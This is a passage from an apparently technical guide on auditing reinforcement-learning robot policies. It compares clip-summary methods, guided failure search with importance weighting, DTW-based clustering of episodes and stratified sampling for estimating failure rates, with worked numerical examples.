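People who saw only frequent states judged very well which policy could reach advanced levels, but judged poorly which needed help. Infrequent states had the reverse effect. Showing two clips of each worked well for both questions. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that people need to see both good and bad moments. Most of the table supports them, but clips of certain states worked well without clips of uncertain ones. That exception holds only for comparing the policies. When the researchers looked at the overcautious policy by itself, people who had seen only certain states were far off about the levels it could reach.

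People who watched the summary with one clip of each kind were the least confident and often wrong, perhaps because six unrelated five-second clips are hard to piece together. Half of the clips also showed rare, uncertain or low-value moments, which may have made the policies look worse than they were.

None of the formats made the third policy's problem clear. People thought it needed practice everywhere, but it mainly struggled to get onto the logs. A few complete games would probably have made this obvious, because the frog would have reached the river every time and gone no further. Short clips can leave out how an episode ends, so an auditor who uses them should also watch some episodes from start to finish.

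The frequency rule is hard to apply to robots. The Frogger policies used four simple features to represent each state, so the researchers could count visits to each one. A humanoid whose state has 151 continuous numbers will almost never visit exactly the same state twice, so someone has to decide which states are similar enough to count together.

The information shown with a clip may matter more than how the clip was chosen. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), participants tried to identify what different driving and Pac-Man policies prioritised. Some saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw frequently visited states. Within each group, some also saw bars showing how much each part of the reward, such as speed or lane position, contributed to the value of an action. The bars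 helped more than HIGHLIGHTS, and HIGHLIGHTS by itself helped only in Pac-Man.

### Where two policies differ

An auditor who has already checked one version of a policy may mainly want to know what changed in the next. Summarizing each version separately is a poor way to find out, because both summaries may show the same few important moments, which both versions handle equally well.

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) let one of the two policies control the game and check at each step which action the other would choose. When the actions differ, the second policy takes over for a few steps so that the program can record where it ends up. The program then rewinds to the disagreement and lets the first policy continue. Afterwards the policies swap roles.

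Most disagreements don't matter, because a car that overtakes on the left often ends up in the same place as one that overtakes on the right. The program therefore ranks them by how far apart the outcomes are:

importance = |V(last state of the first policy) − V(last state of the second)|

Here V is the sum of the two policies' own estimates of how good a state is, after the program puts both estimates on a common scale. The five highest-ranked disagreements become clips that show both policies at once.

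In one experiment, 74 people watched either these clips or HIGHLIGHTS summaries of three Frogger policies, and tried to pick the better policy in each pair. The policies scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS struggled even when one policy scored twice as much as the other. Several called the best policy indecisive. Amitai and Amir attribute this to a single clip of the frog jumping back and forth between logs.

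The second experiment was less decisive. Forty-five people watched both kinds of summary for cars on a motorway and said which trait, such as keeping a distance from other vehicles, was stronger in each policy. Disagreement clips did significantly better in one comparison, largely because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one policy happened to show it only in the bottom lane, so it seemed to prefer that lane. People had no clear preference between the two kinds of summary.

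A short summary can evidently mislead people if one clip stands out or if all the clips happen to look alike. An auditor who gets a strong impression from a few clips should watch more episodes before writing it down.

The main weakness of choosing episodes by disagreement is that it misses faults the policies share. If two versions of a humanoid policy both hop backwards, the comparison will not flag the hopping. The method also assumes a small set of actions. Two policies that output continuous motor commands will differ slightly at every step, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

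The simulator must also be able to return to an earlier moment. PhysX, for example, can't do this exactly once objects are touching, so an auditor using it would have to replay the episode from the start to reach each disagreement.

### A written summary instead of clips

A written summary can describe patterns from more episodes than anyone would watch. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a program turns each observation and action into a sentence, and a language model summarises 50 episodes of these sentences. The test policies moved through small grid worlds, where it is easy to generate such sentences.

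The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192. The participants first watched two minutes of full episodes, then read a text summary and watched a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same policy. 75.5% chose the text as better for understanding the policy's overall behaviour.

Participants then matched a summary to one of three short videos of different policies. Half the conditions used text and half used video. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three policies tested, even though people preferred the text. The data don't show that the text surpassed the videos on this task, although the abstract describes it as matching or surpassing them. For one policy, people who had read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

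Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the policy's actions. The language model had only a record of observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess. Six graduate students in reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos. The average precision was 0.82, with half marks for points that were partly right. One summary included the statement that the policy often looked for walls in its path, and every student who checked that summary rejected the statement.

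A written summary seems most useful to an auditor as a list of things to check. If it describes a robot hesitating near obstacles, the auditor can find those episodes and watch them. But a summary of general patterns could easily omit a failure that happens once in 50 episodes.

These user studies tested whether people could choose between policies, recognise them or judge their traits. None asked people to predict what a policy would do in a new situation. An auditor usually has one policy and has to decide whether it is good enough, which may be harder.

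### Searching for starts that fail

All the methods so far select from past episodes or from moments that come up in ordinary play. If failures are rare enough, there may be none to select. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a team would need to run more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the policy's training took.

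Their alternative is to train a network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of a race track or the humanoid's initial pose. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. They then sample many ordinary starting conditions, run the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until the policy fails.

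They tested this on five policies for each task. These are the medians:

| | Random search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes to find a crash | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid: episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

The times for the guided search exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With training included, the guided search was 27 times as fast on driving and 61 times as fast on the humanoid.

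A simpler method is to rerun the starts that caused failures during training. This often helped on the humanoid, where the median search took 10,000 episodes. But for one humanoid policy it found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle all those starts but still failed from others.

The predictor could also miss a fault that appeared only late in training, because it directs the search towards the kinds of start that made earlier versions of the policy fail. The search also needs a program that detects failure. Uesato and colleagues defined failure as a collision with a wall or a head below a fixed height, both of which are easy to detect. The search could not look for an unnatural gait unless someone had first worked out how to measure one.

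### Why selected clips can't give a failure rate

Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes fail, and the auditor watches the 20 with the lowest robustness scores. If all 10 failures are among them, half of the clips show a failure because of how they were selected, although the true failure rate is 1%. Choosing clips for high return can instead understate the failure rate, so 20 clean clips chosen this way do not give the 13.9% upper bound that 20 clean clips chosen at random would.

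An auditor can correct for selection if every episode's chance of being chosen is known. Each failure then gets an importance weight, equal to the chance of that start in ordinary use divided by its chance in the selected sample:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of the weights of the failures

Here n is the number of episodes in the selected sample. Suppose 10% of starts in ordinary use are hard and the rest are easy, but the auditor tests 50 of each. Five episodes with hard starts fail and none with easy starts do, so the raw failure rate is 5%. Each failure has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which is the share of hard starts in ordinary use divided by their share in the sample. The estimated failure rate in ordinary use is therefore (5 × 0.2)/100, or 1%.

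That estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, but it is very uncertain. Even if fifty episodes from easy starts are all clean, the failure rate from easy starts could still be as high as 5.8%, and these starts make up most of ordinary use.

Uesato and colleagues use the same weights with their predictor. To estimate the true rate within a factor of three with 95% reliability, they needed 750 guided episodes on driving, compared with 11,000 random ones. On the humanoid they needed 15,000 guided episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones.

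The correction works only if every start that could lead to failure has some chance of being selected. Watching only the 20 lowest-scoring episodes gives the others no chance, so no weighting can recover the failure rate. Choosing episodes by HIGHLIGHTS or critical states has the same problem. Even when every such start has some chance, the estimate will usually be too low if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous kind of start as safe, because the search will seldom try it.

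As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests in parallel. If the random test finds several failures, the team uses its estimate. Otherwise, the team uses the estimate from the guided test. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing.

### Combining the two

Most audits by eye are much smaller, and a simpler division is enough. With time for 60 clips, an auditor could draw 40 complete episodes at random before looking at any scores, then add 20 selected ones: the lowest scores on each requirement, a few critical moments, and some failures from a guided search. The balance should depend on the purpose. A team that is still fixing the policy could select more, and a team about to deploy it needs a larger random sample. (Sampling within groups of similar episodes can make the random part go further.)

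Mixing the selected clips with the others and hiding which are which keeps the viewer from marking the selected ones more harshly. The selected clips also add failures, which may counter the viewer's tendency to miss rare targets. Because full episodes and short clips look different, hiding the source works best if the selected moments are also shown as full episodes.

Afterwards, the auditor separates the two sets again and uses only the 40 random episodes to estimate the failure rate. If all 40 show no faults and three of the selected episodes show the robot dragging a foot, the auditor can report that the fault exists and that the overall failure rate is probably below 7.2%.

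That may be too loose to be useful, but the selected clips can help tighten it. Once the auditor knows what a dragging foot looks like in the log, a program can search all 1,000 episodes for it. Someone then has to watch a few randomly chosen episodes from both the flagged and unflagged groups, because such rules can be as unreliable as the artifact detector was outside RoboTwin.

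## Grouping episodes into clusters of similar behaviour

An auditor can search the logs for a specific fault, such as a dragging foot, only if someone already knows about it. To look for faults that nobody has described yet in thousands of episodes, the auditor can use a program to group the episodes into clusters, based on how similar they are under a chosen distance measure, and then watch a few from each cluster.

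Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes, always in the same way. Twenty random clips would probably miss the failure. But if the program makes 20 clusters and the 10 failures form one of them, watching one clip per cluster will show it. If the failures are scattered among successful episodes, the clusters don't help.

The auditor has to choose which features to compare and how to scale them, compute a distance between every pair of episodes, run a clustering method, choose the number of clusters, and watch each cluster's episodes to name it. Each of these choices can change the result.

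### Features and scales

The features can be logged states, summaries such as mean speed, or data from inside the policy. Information left out of the features can't affect the clusters. For example, clustering only on the four quantities in the walk task's reward could group the backward hop with the walks.

Mixing units distorts distances between episodes, as it distorts combined robustness scores. If a fall changes the height by 1 metre and grip force varies by 5 newtons between good episodes, the harmless variation in grip force contributes 25 times as much to the squared distance as the fall does.

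Converting each signal to z-scores, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, avoids this. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) convert their signals this way in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* before grouping the moments of a simulated robot's gait. But z-scores give every signal equal weight, which is not always sensible. Most of the numbers in the humanoid's state describe its hands, so the hands would account for about two-thirds of the distance between two walks. For a walking task, it would be better to drop most of those numbers.

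### Dynamic time warping

The simplest distance compares two episodes one time step at a time. It needs episodes of equal length, and it exaggerates differences in timing. Two otherwise identical walks that start on opposite feet would look different at every time step.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) first aligns two episodes. It can pair one step of either episode with several steps of the other, as long as the two first steps are paired, the two last steps are paired, and the alignment never goes backwards. Among all such alignments, DTW finds the one with the smallest total distance between paired steps.

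For two series a and b, pairing aᵢ with bⱼ costs (aᵢ − bⱼ)². (With several signals, the cost is the sum of their squared differences.) Let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i values of a with the first j values of b. Then

C(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + min{C(i−1, j−1), C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1)}

The calculation starts from C(0, 0) = 0, with every other entry in row 0 and column 0 set to infinity. The last entry is the DTW distance. For a = (0, 1, 2) and b = (0, 0, 1, 2), the entries are:

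| | b₁ = 0 | b₂ = 0 | b₃ = 1 | b₄ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁ = 0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **a₂ = 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **a₃ = 2** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

For example, the entry for a₂ and b₃ is the difference between their values, which is 0 because both are 1, plus the smallest of the entries above it (1), to its left (1) and diagonally up and to the left (0). The best alignment follows the zeros from the top left to the bottom right. It pairs the single 0 in a with both zeros in b, and the distance is 0.

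Suppose these numbers are a robot's position in metres, logged once a second, and the task is to reach 2 metres by the third reading. The robot in a succeeds, but the robot in b fails because it waits for a second before setting off. The DTW distance between a and b is still 0, and would be even if the wait lasted a minute. A slow and a fast performance can therefore share a cluster even when the task has a deadline.

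Adding speed as a feature helps only sometimes. The speeds in this example are (1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their DTW distance is 1. But if one robot starts by standing still for a second and the other for a minute, DTW can match the short wait to the whole of the long one without adding to the distance. Checking the deadline separately is safer.

Another option is to limit the warping with a Sakoe-Chiba band, which lets two steps pair only if their step numbers are close enough. This also saves computing time, since a full comparison of two 1,000-step episodes requires computing a million entries, and 1,000 episodes make 499,500 pairs.

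DTW is the most popular distance of this kind, but it may not be the best. *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (Holder, Middlehurst and Bagnall, 2022) compared nine distances that realign series by how well the resulting clusters recovered known classes in a standard collection of datasets. DTW did worse than the plain step-by-step distance with k-means, which represents each cluster by an average, and was not significantly better with k-medoids, which represents each cluster by one of its members (the medoid).

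Move-split-merge performed best. It penalises stretching or compressing a series, so it would not treat the waiting robot as identical to the prompt one. Holder and colleagues used series of equal length with known labels, so the ranking might differ for robot logs, but their results are still a good reason to try more than one distance measure.

### Where to cut the tree

Hierarchical clustering starts with every episode as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges are drawn as a tree, called a dendrogram, in which the height of each merge is the distance between the two clusters it joined. Cutting the tree at some height keeps the merges below the cut and undoes those above it.

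The program also needs a rule for the distance between two clusters. Complete linkage uses the distance between their two most dissimilar members. As an example, take five episodes with mean speeds of 0, 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 metres per second, compared by speed alone:

| Cut height (m/s) | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.8 / 1.0 / 1.3 |
| 0.15 | 0, 0.1 / 0.8 / 1.0 / 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.1 / 0.8, 1.0 / 1.3 |
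| 0.6 | 0, 0.1 / 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 |
| 1.4 | all five together |

A cut at 0.6 works for checking whether the robot moves at all, but is too coarse for checking whether it keeps to 1 metre per second.

Some teams set the cut as a fraction of the highest merge, so a single outlier can change how the other episodes are grouped. The highest merge here is at 1.3, so a 30% cut falls at 0.39 and gives three clusters. Adding a sixth episode, in which a simulator error moves the robot at 5 metres per second, raises the highest merge to 5 and the 30% cut to 1.5. The episode in which the robot stood still then falls into the same cluster as those in which it walked.

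He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, used relative cuts to count the behaviour patterns of policies in five simulated tasks. For each policy, they trained a challenger on the policy's own test logs and looked for starting states from which the challenger earned a higher return. They then clustered the original policy's episodes from those starts, using DTW. These are averages over five runs:

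| Task | Episodes | Clusters, 10% cut | 20% cut | 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 106 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Mountain Car (driving up a hill) | 3,752 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum) | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

The finest clustering puts nearly every Walker2D episode in its own cluster. Even the coarsest produces 445 clusters, averaging about 3.5 episodes each. He et al. treat each cluster as a behavioural pattern and link the low number of clusters in Mountain Car to its simple states and actions.

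A viewer probably wouldn't see 445 different ways of walking. DTW adds up small differences in every signal over as many as 1,000 steps, so two ordinary walks can be far apart. Clustering would still save some time, because watching one 8-second clip from each of 445 clusters takes about an hour, compared with almost three and a half hours for all the episodes. With 1,506 clusters, it would save almost no time.

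### Choosing the number of clusters

Instead of picking a height by hand, a team can use the silhouette score. For each episode, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the episode fits well in its cluster and negative if it would fit better in another. The program averages the score over all episodes for each possible number of clusters and chooses the number with the highest average.

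*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) applied this score to 1,000 episodes of a combat task in StarCraft II. The policy had to destroy an enemy command centre. It did so in 36% of episodes, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

The features were 13 time series measuring "interestingness", an idea Sequeira and Gervasio had earlier used to pick clips. Most came from the policy's own outputs, such as its estimate of how good the situation was and how strongly it favoured one order over the others. The team compared episodes with DTW and clustered them with complete linkage.

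The silhouette score was highest for eight clusters, but one of them held a single episode, so Sequeira and colleagues analysed the seven-cluster result, which scored second best. That choice makes sense for describing how the policy usually plays, but an auditor should watch the lone episode first, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 episodes could also end up in a cluster of its own.

The silhouette score can also favour too few clusters. Yasui and colleagues grouped single time steps to find the phases of a gait. They note that coarse groupings of continuous motion tend to score higher whether or not they match real phases. Their method added the action, the next state and the next action to the features, because two moments with the same posture can lead to different movements. It also used a different rule for choosing the number of clusters. On Walker2D, the average number of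 phases rose from 6.3 to 12.3, while the silhouette score fell from 0.54 to 0.49. The comparison changed the features and the rule together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The best number of clusters may also change. *DISEIL* (2026) groups a robot's failed attempts to push a block into a target position. Selecting the number of groups by silhouette score gave three most often, but the number varied from round to round, and the paper warns that three is not the number of ways to fail.

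### Watching and naming the clusters

Someone then has to watch several episodes from each cluster and write down what those episodes have in common. Sometimes this is easy. In one of the three clusters in *DISEIL*, the robot brings the block to the goal but leaves it almost upside down. In another, the arm never makes useful contact, and in the third, the robot pushes the block but leaves it at an angle.

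*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) grouped a robot's camera sequences from collisions in simulated offices. The clusters included collisions with thin protruding objects, collisions with featureless surfaces, and misjudged narrow gaps. Several clusters matched types of failure that researchers had already identified by hand, which is good evidence that clusters can correspond to real causes. But every episode ended in a collision, so the result doesn't show whether the method would separate collisions from safe runs.

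A cluster's name can also make ordinary behaviour sound like a fault. A robot that pauses before dropping a cup may pause just as often before placing one safely. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, handles this by clustering successes as well and discarding any failure cluster whose centre falls inside a success cluster. An auditor could make the same comparison before treating the pause as a fault.

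The StarCraft clusters were harder to interpret as good or bad. They were divided mainly by the type of infantry the episode started with, which the policy did not choose. One cluster combined attacks on an undefended command centre with episodes in which the infantry died attacking a secondary target. Another held only three episodes, in which the policy gained aircraft but lost all its infantry.

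One difficulty is that a single episode can contain several behaviours. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore cluster short stretches of an episode. A neural network turns each stretch of states and actions into codes from a fixed list. A program then builds a graph that links the codes, based on how often one follows another and how far apart they are, and cuts the graph into groups. (In the formula as printed, a larger distance makes two codes count as more similar, the reverse of the stated aim, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.)

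In the submarine game Seaquest, the method produced ten clusters. Some had clear names, such as moving left or filling up with oxygen, but three had the same name, "exploration variety". These could be three behaviours that a viewer can't tell apart, or one behaviour that the method split into three. In a small grid world with lava, Rishav and colleagues found one cluster hard to interpret by eye.

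They also tuned the balance between the two components of the links until people could interpret the clusters. This is reasonable for making explanations, but the clusters' neat names are then partly a product of the tuning, so they are weak evidence that the policy has ten separate behaviours.

### Patterns that disappear with more data

In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier study that had found meaningful behaviours in clusters of trajectories. In a grid world, they confirmed three: reaching the goal in the top right corner, reaching the goal from the middle of the grid, and falling into lava. They accepted a name for a cluster's behaviour only if it fitted more than 90% of the cluster's trajectories.

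They also found a new pattern in which all the trajectories in a cluster had the same length. It appeared with 60 trajectories under two clustering methods, but vanished with 250. The three original behaviours were still there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the clusters became coarser because their number stayed fixed while the data grew. With ten clusters, the average size would go from 6 trajectories to 25. A shared feature is much easier to find among six trajectories than among 25, especially for someone looking through many possible patterns. The two clustering methods had agreed on the pattern, so trying a second method would not have exposed the problem.

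The results were worse in more complicated environments. In Seaquest, the team could confirm only one of the three behaviours that the original study had named. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot and the closest of these environments to the robots an auditor might check, they could not identify any. They had to write the code for both environments from scratch and did not search exhaustively, so the behaviours may exist even though the team could not find them by following the published description.

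An auditor can test for this before relying on a cluster's name, for example by clustering a random half of the episodes, then the full set, and counting how many pairs of episodes that shared a cluster the first time still do. Repeating this with other scales and cut heights shows which clusters depend on a particular setting. A cluster that persists is probably not an accident of the sample, but it may still have nothing to do with the task, as the division by type of infantry would probably pass all of these tests.

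### Comparing groups on video

Most of these studies present clusters as plots or lists. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for watching them. The interface is designed to collect preferences for training, but much of it would suit an audit.

One half of the screen shows the tree of clusters as a circular chart. Each segment of the inner ring is one behaviour, and the outer rings show the larger groups it belongs to. Clicking a segment shows its videos in the other half, where the user compares two groups, moves or removes clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. Lines across the chart show which behaviours the user has already compared and suggest what to compare next.

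The tree comes from hierarchical clustering with dynamic time warping (DTW). Over ten cases, the environment's true reward varied significantly less within the tree's clusters than within groups picked from flat PCA and t-SNE maps.

Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work tried the interface and a standard one that shows two videos at a time. They judged a simulated hopper, first by how far it moved to the right and then, in close cases, by its height. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each tool, and the order varied between participants.

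| | Two videos | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Mean reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The first row sounds more impressive than it is. A single answer about two groups counts as several preferences, one for each clip in the larger group. Comparing eight clips with five yields eight preferences, so people did not necessarily make more judgements or watch more closely. The difference in error rate is small for ten people. The policies trained with the group interface were better in seven of the ten sessions, but the difference in mean reward was not statistically significant. (The abstract's gain of 69% comes from simulated users, who chose groups by their true average return. Real viewers don't have that information.)

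Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. One participant who did very well with both tools called it "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the group interface for fewer than 200 behaviours at a time. They also note that the chart doesn't show what a group looks like until the user selects it, and that a preview of representative clips would help.

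For an audit, exploring the clips seems more valuable than judging them in groups. A viewer who passes a group of eight clips because most of them look good also passes any clip in it where the robot lands on its head. The study measured preferences, so it didn't test whether people notice such a clip.

### Is one cluster one behaviour?

Mountain Car is a good test case because it is simple. Its state is only a position and a velocity. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill, so it often has to roll back and build up speed first. He et al. found three or four patterns of behaviour in this task, while Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, found 17 or 42.

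The two teams used different policies, and Remman and Lekkas clustered pieces of episodes, while He and colleagues clustered whole episodes. Remman and Lekkas described each moment by 64 numbers from inside the policy's network. They found 17 clusters using all 64 numbers and 42 when they first compressed them to 13 numbers. Both results came from the same 100 episodes, so the policy does not explain the difference.

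Some of the 17 clusters clearly mixed behaviours. One included a car moving and accelerating right, a car moving right but accelerating left, and a car moving and accelerating left. Even among the 42 clusters, two episodes began in the same cluster, but the car drove directly to the goal in one and went up the opposite hill first in the other.

The clusters were still useful because the odd mixture led the researchers to a region where the policy chose poor actions. From one state there, forcing a different first action got the car to the goal five steps sooner. In another case, changing the first three actions saved four steps. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that someone who knew such a simple task well could have found these mistakes without clustering.

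The features, their scale, the distance measure and the cut generally determine which episodes end up in the same cluster, and the auditor can set all four without stating what the task requires. Holder and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts patients into men and women. Each group is uniform in one respect, but that doesn't make the grouping useful to a doctor.

A violation can also be too brief to affect the distance much. Suppose two episodes each have 10 signals and 200 steps, and after alignment every signal differs by 0.2 standard deviations at every step because no two runs are the same. These differences add 10 × 200 × 0.2² = 80 to the DTW distance. If the robot also breaks its force limit at a single step in one episode, with a spike of 5 standard deviations, that adds about 25. The harmless variation adds about three times as much as the violation, so the two episodes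 may well share a cluster although one passes and the other fails.

Episodes with similar behaviour can also end up far apart in feature space. If the features include the robot's position on a map, an episode where it walks north will be far from one where it walks east, even if the gaits are identical and both episodes pass.

If the requirements are written down, the auditor can check whether the clusters reflect them by having a program compute every episode's robustness score on each requirement and list the scores by cluster. If a cluster contains both passes and violations, the auditor should separate the two before choosing clips. For faults that no written requirement covers, a quick check is to watch the two episodes in a cluster that are furthest apart. If the agent walks in one and hops in the other, the cut is too high or the features are wrong.

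## How well one episode represents its cluster

Clustering saves viewing time only if the auditor can watch a few episodes from each cluster and conclude something about the rest. An episode can be representative of its cluster in two senses. Its logged signals may be close to those of the other members, or a viewer may be likely to give it the same verdict as them. A program can find a close episode because it has already computed the distances. Whether that episode also shares the others' verdict depends on whether the distance reflects what makes the task succeed or fail.

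Take an invented example. A robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, and a program has sorted 1,000 episodes into four clusters:

| Cluster | What the arm does | Episodes | Failures | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Moves straight to the shelf and lets go | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Slow | Pauses on the way | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Edge | Lets go at the front edge, where the cup may tip off | 100 | 50 | 50% |
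| Missed | Closes the gripper beside the cup | 50 | 50 | 100% |

In total, 122 episodes (12.2%) fail. The auditor knows the cluster sizes but not the last two columns, and has to estimate those columns by watching episodes.

The Edge cluster is hard to represent with one episode because the cup stays up in some episodes and tips off in others. The arm moves in almost the same way in all 100, and the outcome is decided in the last half second, which is too short to add much to the distance. De Moura, Gervreau-Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *Fast maneuver recovery from aerial observation*, describe the same problem with the paths of cars, cyclists and pedestrians filmed by drone. They warn that clustering with dynamic time warping can mix paths that share a long stretch but differ in small but important ways where they begin or end. This is a problem for robot tasks, many of which succeed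 or fail at the very end.

### Measuring closeness and agreement

The medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to all the others. For a cluster C and a distance d, it is

m = the episode i in C that minimises Σ d(i, j), summed over every j in C

An episode's distance rank is its position when the cluster's members are sorted by distance from the medoid, which has rank 1. Each episode also has a silhouette value, which is highest when the episode is much closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. Programs average these values to choose the number of clusters.

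All three measure closeness. Agreement needs a different number, the verdict purity:

verdict purity = (the larger of the number of passes and the number of failures) / (number of episodes in the cluster)

It can't fall below 50%, and a cluster in which everything fails is as pure as one in which everything passes.

The closeness score can be good even when the agreement score is bad. Suppose a small cluster holds five episodes, and the program compared them only by the arm's average speed. The episodes in the nearest other cluster are all faster, averaging 31 centimetres per second.

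| Speed (cm/s) | Total distance to the others | Distance rank | Silhouette value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 4 | 0.77 | Fail |
| 12 | 13 | 2 | 0.83 | Fail |
| 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.83 | Pass |
| 15 | 14 | 3 | 0.78 | Fail |
| 19 | 26 | 5 | 0.46 | Fail |

The episode at 13 centimetres per second is the medoid, and no other member has a higher silhouette value. It passes, but the other four episodes in the cluster fail. The verdict purity is therefore 80%, yet an auditor who watched only the medoid would pass the whole cluster.

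De Moura and colleagues found the silhouette value a poor guide for pedestrians, whose many clusters lay close together. An episode can have a low value simply because a similar cluster is nearby, even if both clusters consist entirely of good walks.

A program can compute the distances before anyone watches a video, but it can compute purity only for requirements that somebody has written down. For requirements that need a viewer's judgement, the auditor has to estimate purity by watching clips. A single clip gives no estimate, because there is no second episode to compare it with.

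A high average purity can also hide a mixed cluster. If the auditor knew every verdict in the shelf example, the average purity, weighted by cluster size, would be 92.8%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the Direct and Slow clusters, while the verdicts in the Edge cluster are evenly split.

### Medoid, random, extreme or spread out

An auditor could pick clips from a cluster in four ways:

| Choice | What it is good for | What it leaves open |
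|---|---|---|
| Medoid | Naming the cluster and describing its usual motion | How many members fail |
| Random members | Estimating the failure share and putting a bound on it | Rare failures, unless the sample is large |
| Extreme member (farthest from the medoid) | Checking whether the cluster mixes different behaviours | How common the odd behaviour is |
| Spread of members | Seeing the range of behaviour in a few clips | How common each kind is |

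The medoid has a practical advantage over an average of several time series because it is a real episode with a video. De Moura and colleagues also note that the usual way of averaging series under time warping always gives a result as long as the longest series.

A program can pick a spread of episodes with farthest-point sampling, which starts from one episode and repeatedly adds the member farthest from everything picked so far. In the five-episode cluster, a program starting from the medoid at 13 would next pick 19 and then 10.

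*DISEIL* combines several of these choices. To give its language model examples of one kind of failure, the program first selects the episode nearest the cluster's mean, then the one with the highest peak in the robot policy's own error measure, and fills any remaining places by farthest-point sampling. This is a sensible way to explain a known type of failure, but it would be a bad way to find out how common the failure is because it deliberately favours unusual episodes.

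Only the randomly chosen members can be used to bound the share of failures, because the distances fully determine the other choices. Watching the medoids again would not help, because they would be the same clips.

In the shelf example, suppose the auditor watches one medoid per cluster and gives every member its medoid's verdict. The Direct and Slow medoids will most likely pass, and the Missed medoid must fail. The estimated failure rate is then 5% if the Edge medoid passes and 15% if it fails. The true rate is 12.2%, so the 5% estimate is less than half the true rate, and the 15% estimate is fairly close only because its errors offset each other.

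Picking one random clip per cluster would usually be no better. About 94% of the time, the Direct and Slow clips would both pass, and the estimate would again be 5% or 15%. Occasionally, a failing clip from the Direct cluster would push it to 65% or more. These outliers make the estimate right on average, but an auditor who got one would still have an estimate that was far off.

So few clips also give a very weak bound on the share of failures in a cluster. By the formula for random samples with no failures, one passing clip rules out only a failure share above 95%, at 95% confidence. Five passing clips rule out a share above about 45%. If five clips from the Direct cluster pass, about 270 of its 600 episodes could still be failures.

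### Estimating the overall failure rate

Statisticians call this approach stratified sampling. The auditor divides the episodes into groups (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by group size. With clusters as the groups:

estimated failure rate = Σ (N_h / N) × p̂_h

N_h is the number of episodes in cluster h, N is the total number of episodes, and p̂_h is the share of clips sampled from cluster h that fail. If five clips from each cluster give 0, 0, 3 and 5 failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.10 × 3/5 + 0.05 × 5/5, or 11%.

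Each episode must belong to exactly one cluster, and the auditor should fix the clusters and the number of clips before seeing any verdicts. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which uses the same estimate for human ratings on a limited budget, also sets its quotas in advance. It groups items by their automatic scores but averages only the human ratings. An auditor can likewise group episodes by robustness score and have the viewer judge whether each clip passes or fails.

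The samples are independent, so their variances add up, as *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories* (2024) explains. If the auditor draws n_h clips from cluster h, and p_h is that cluster's true failure share, the variance is approximately

Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

(An exact version has a small correction for drawing without replacement, which hardly changes the numbers here.) For the shelf example:

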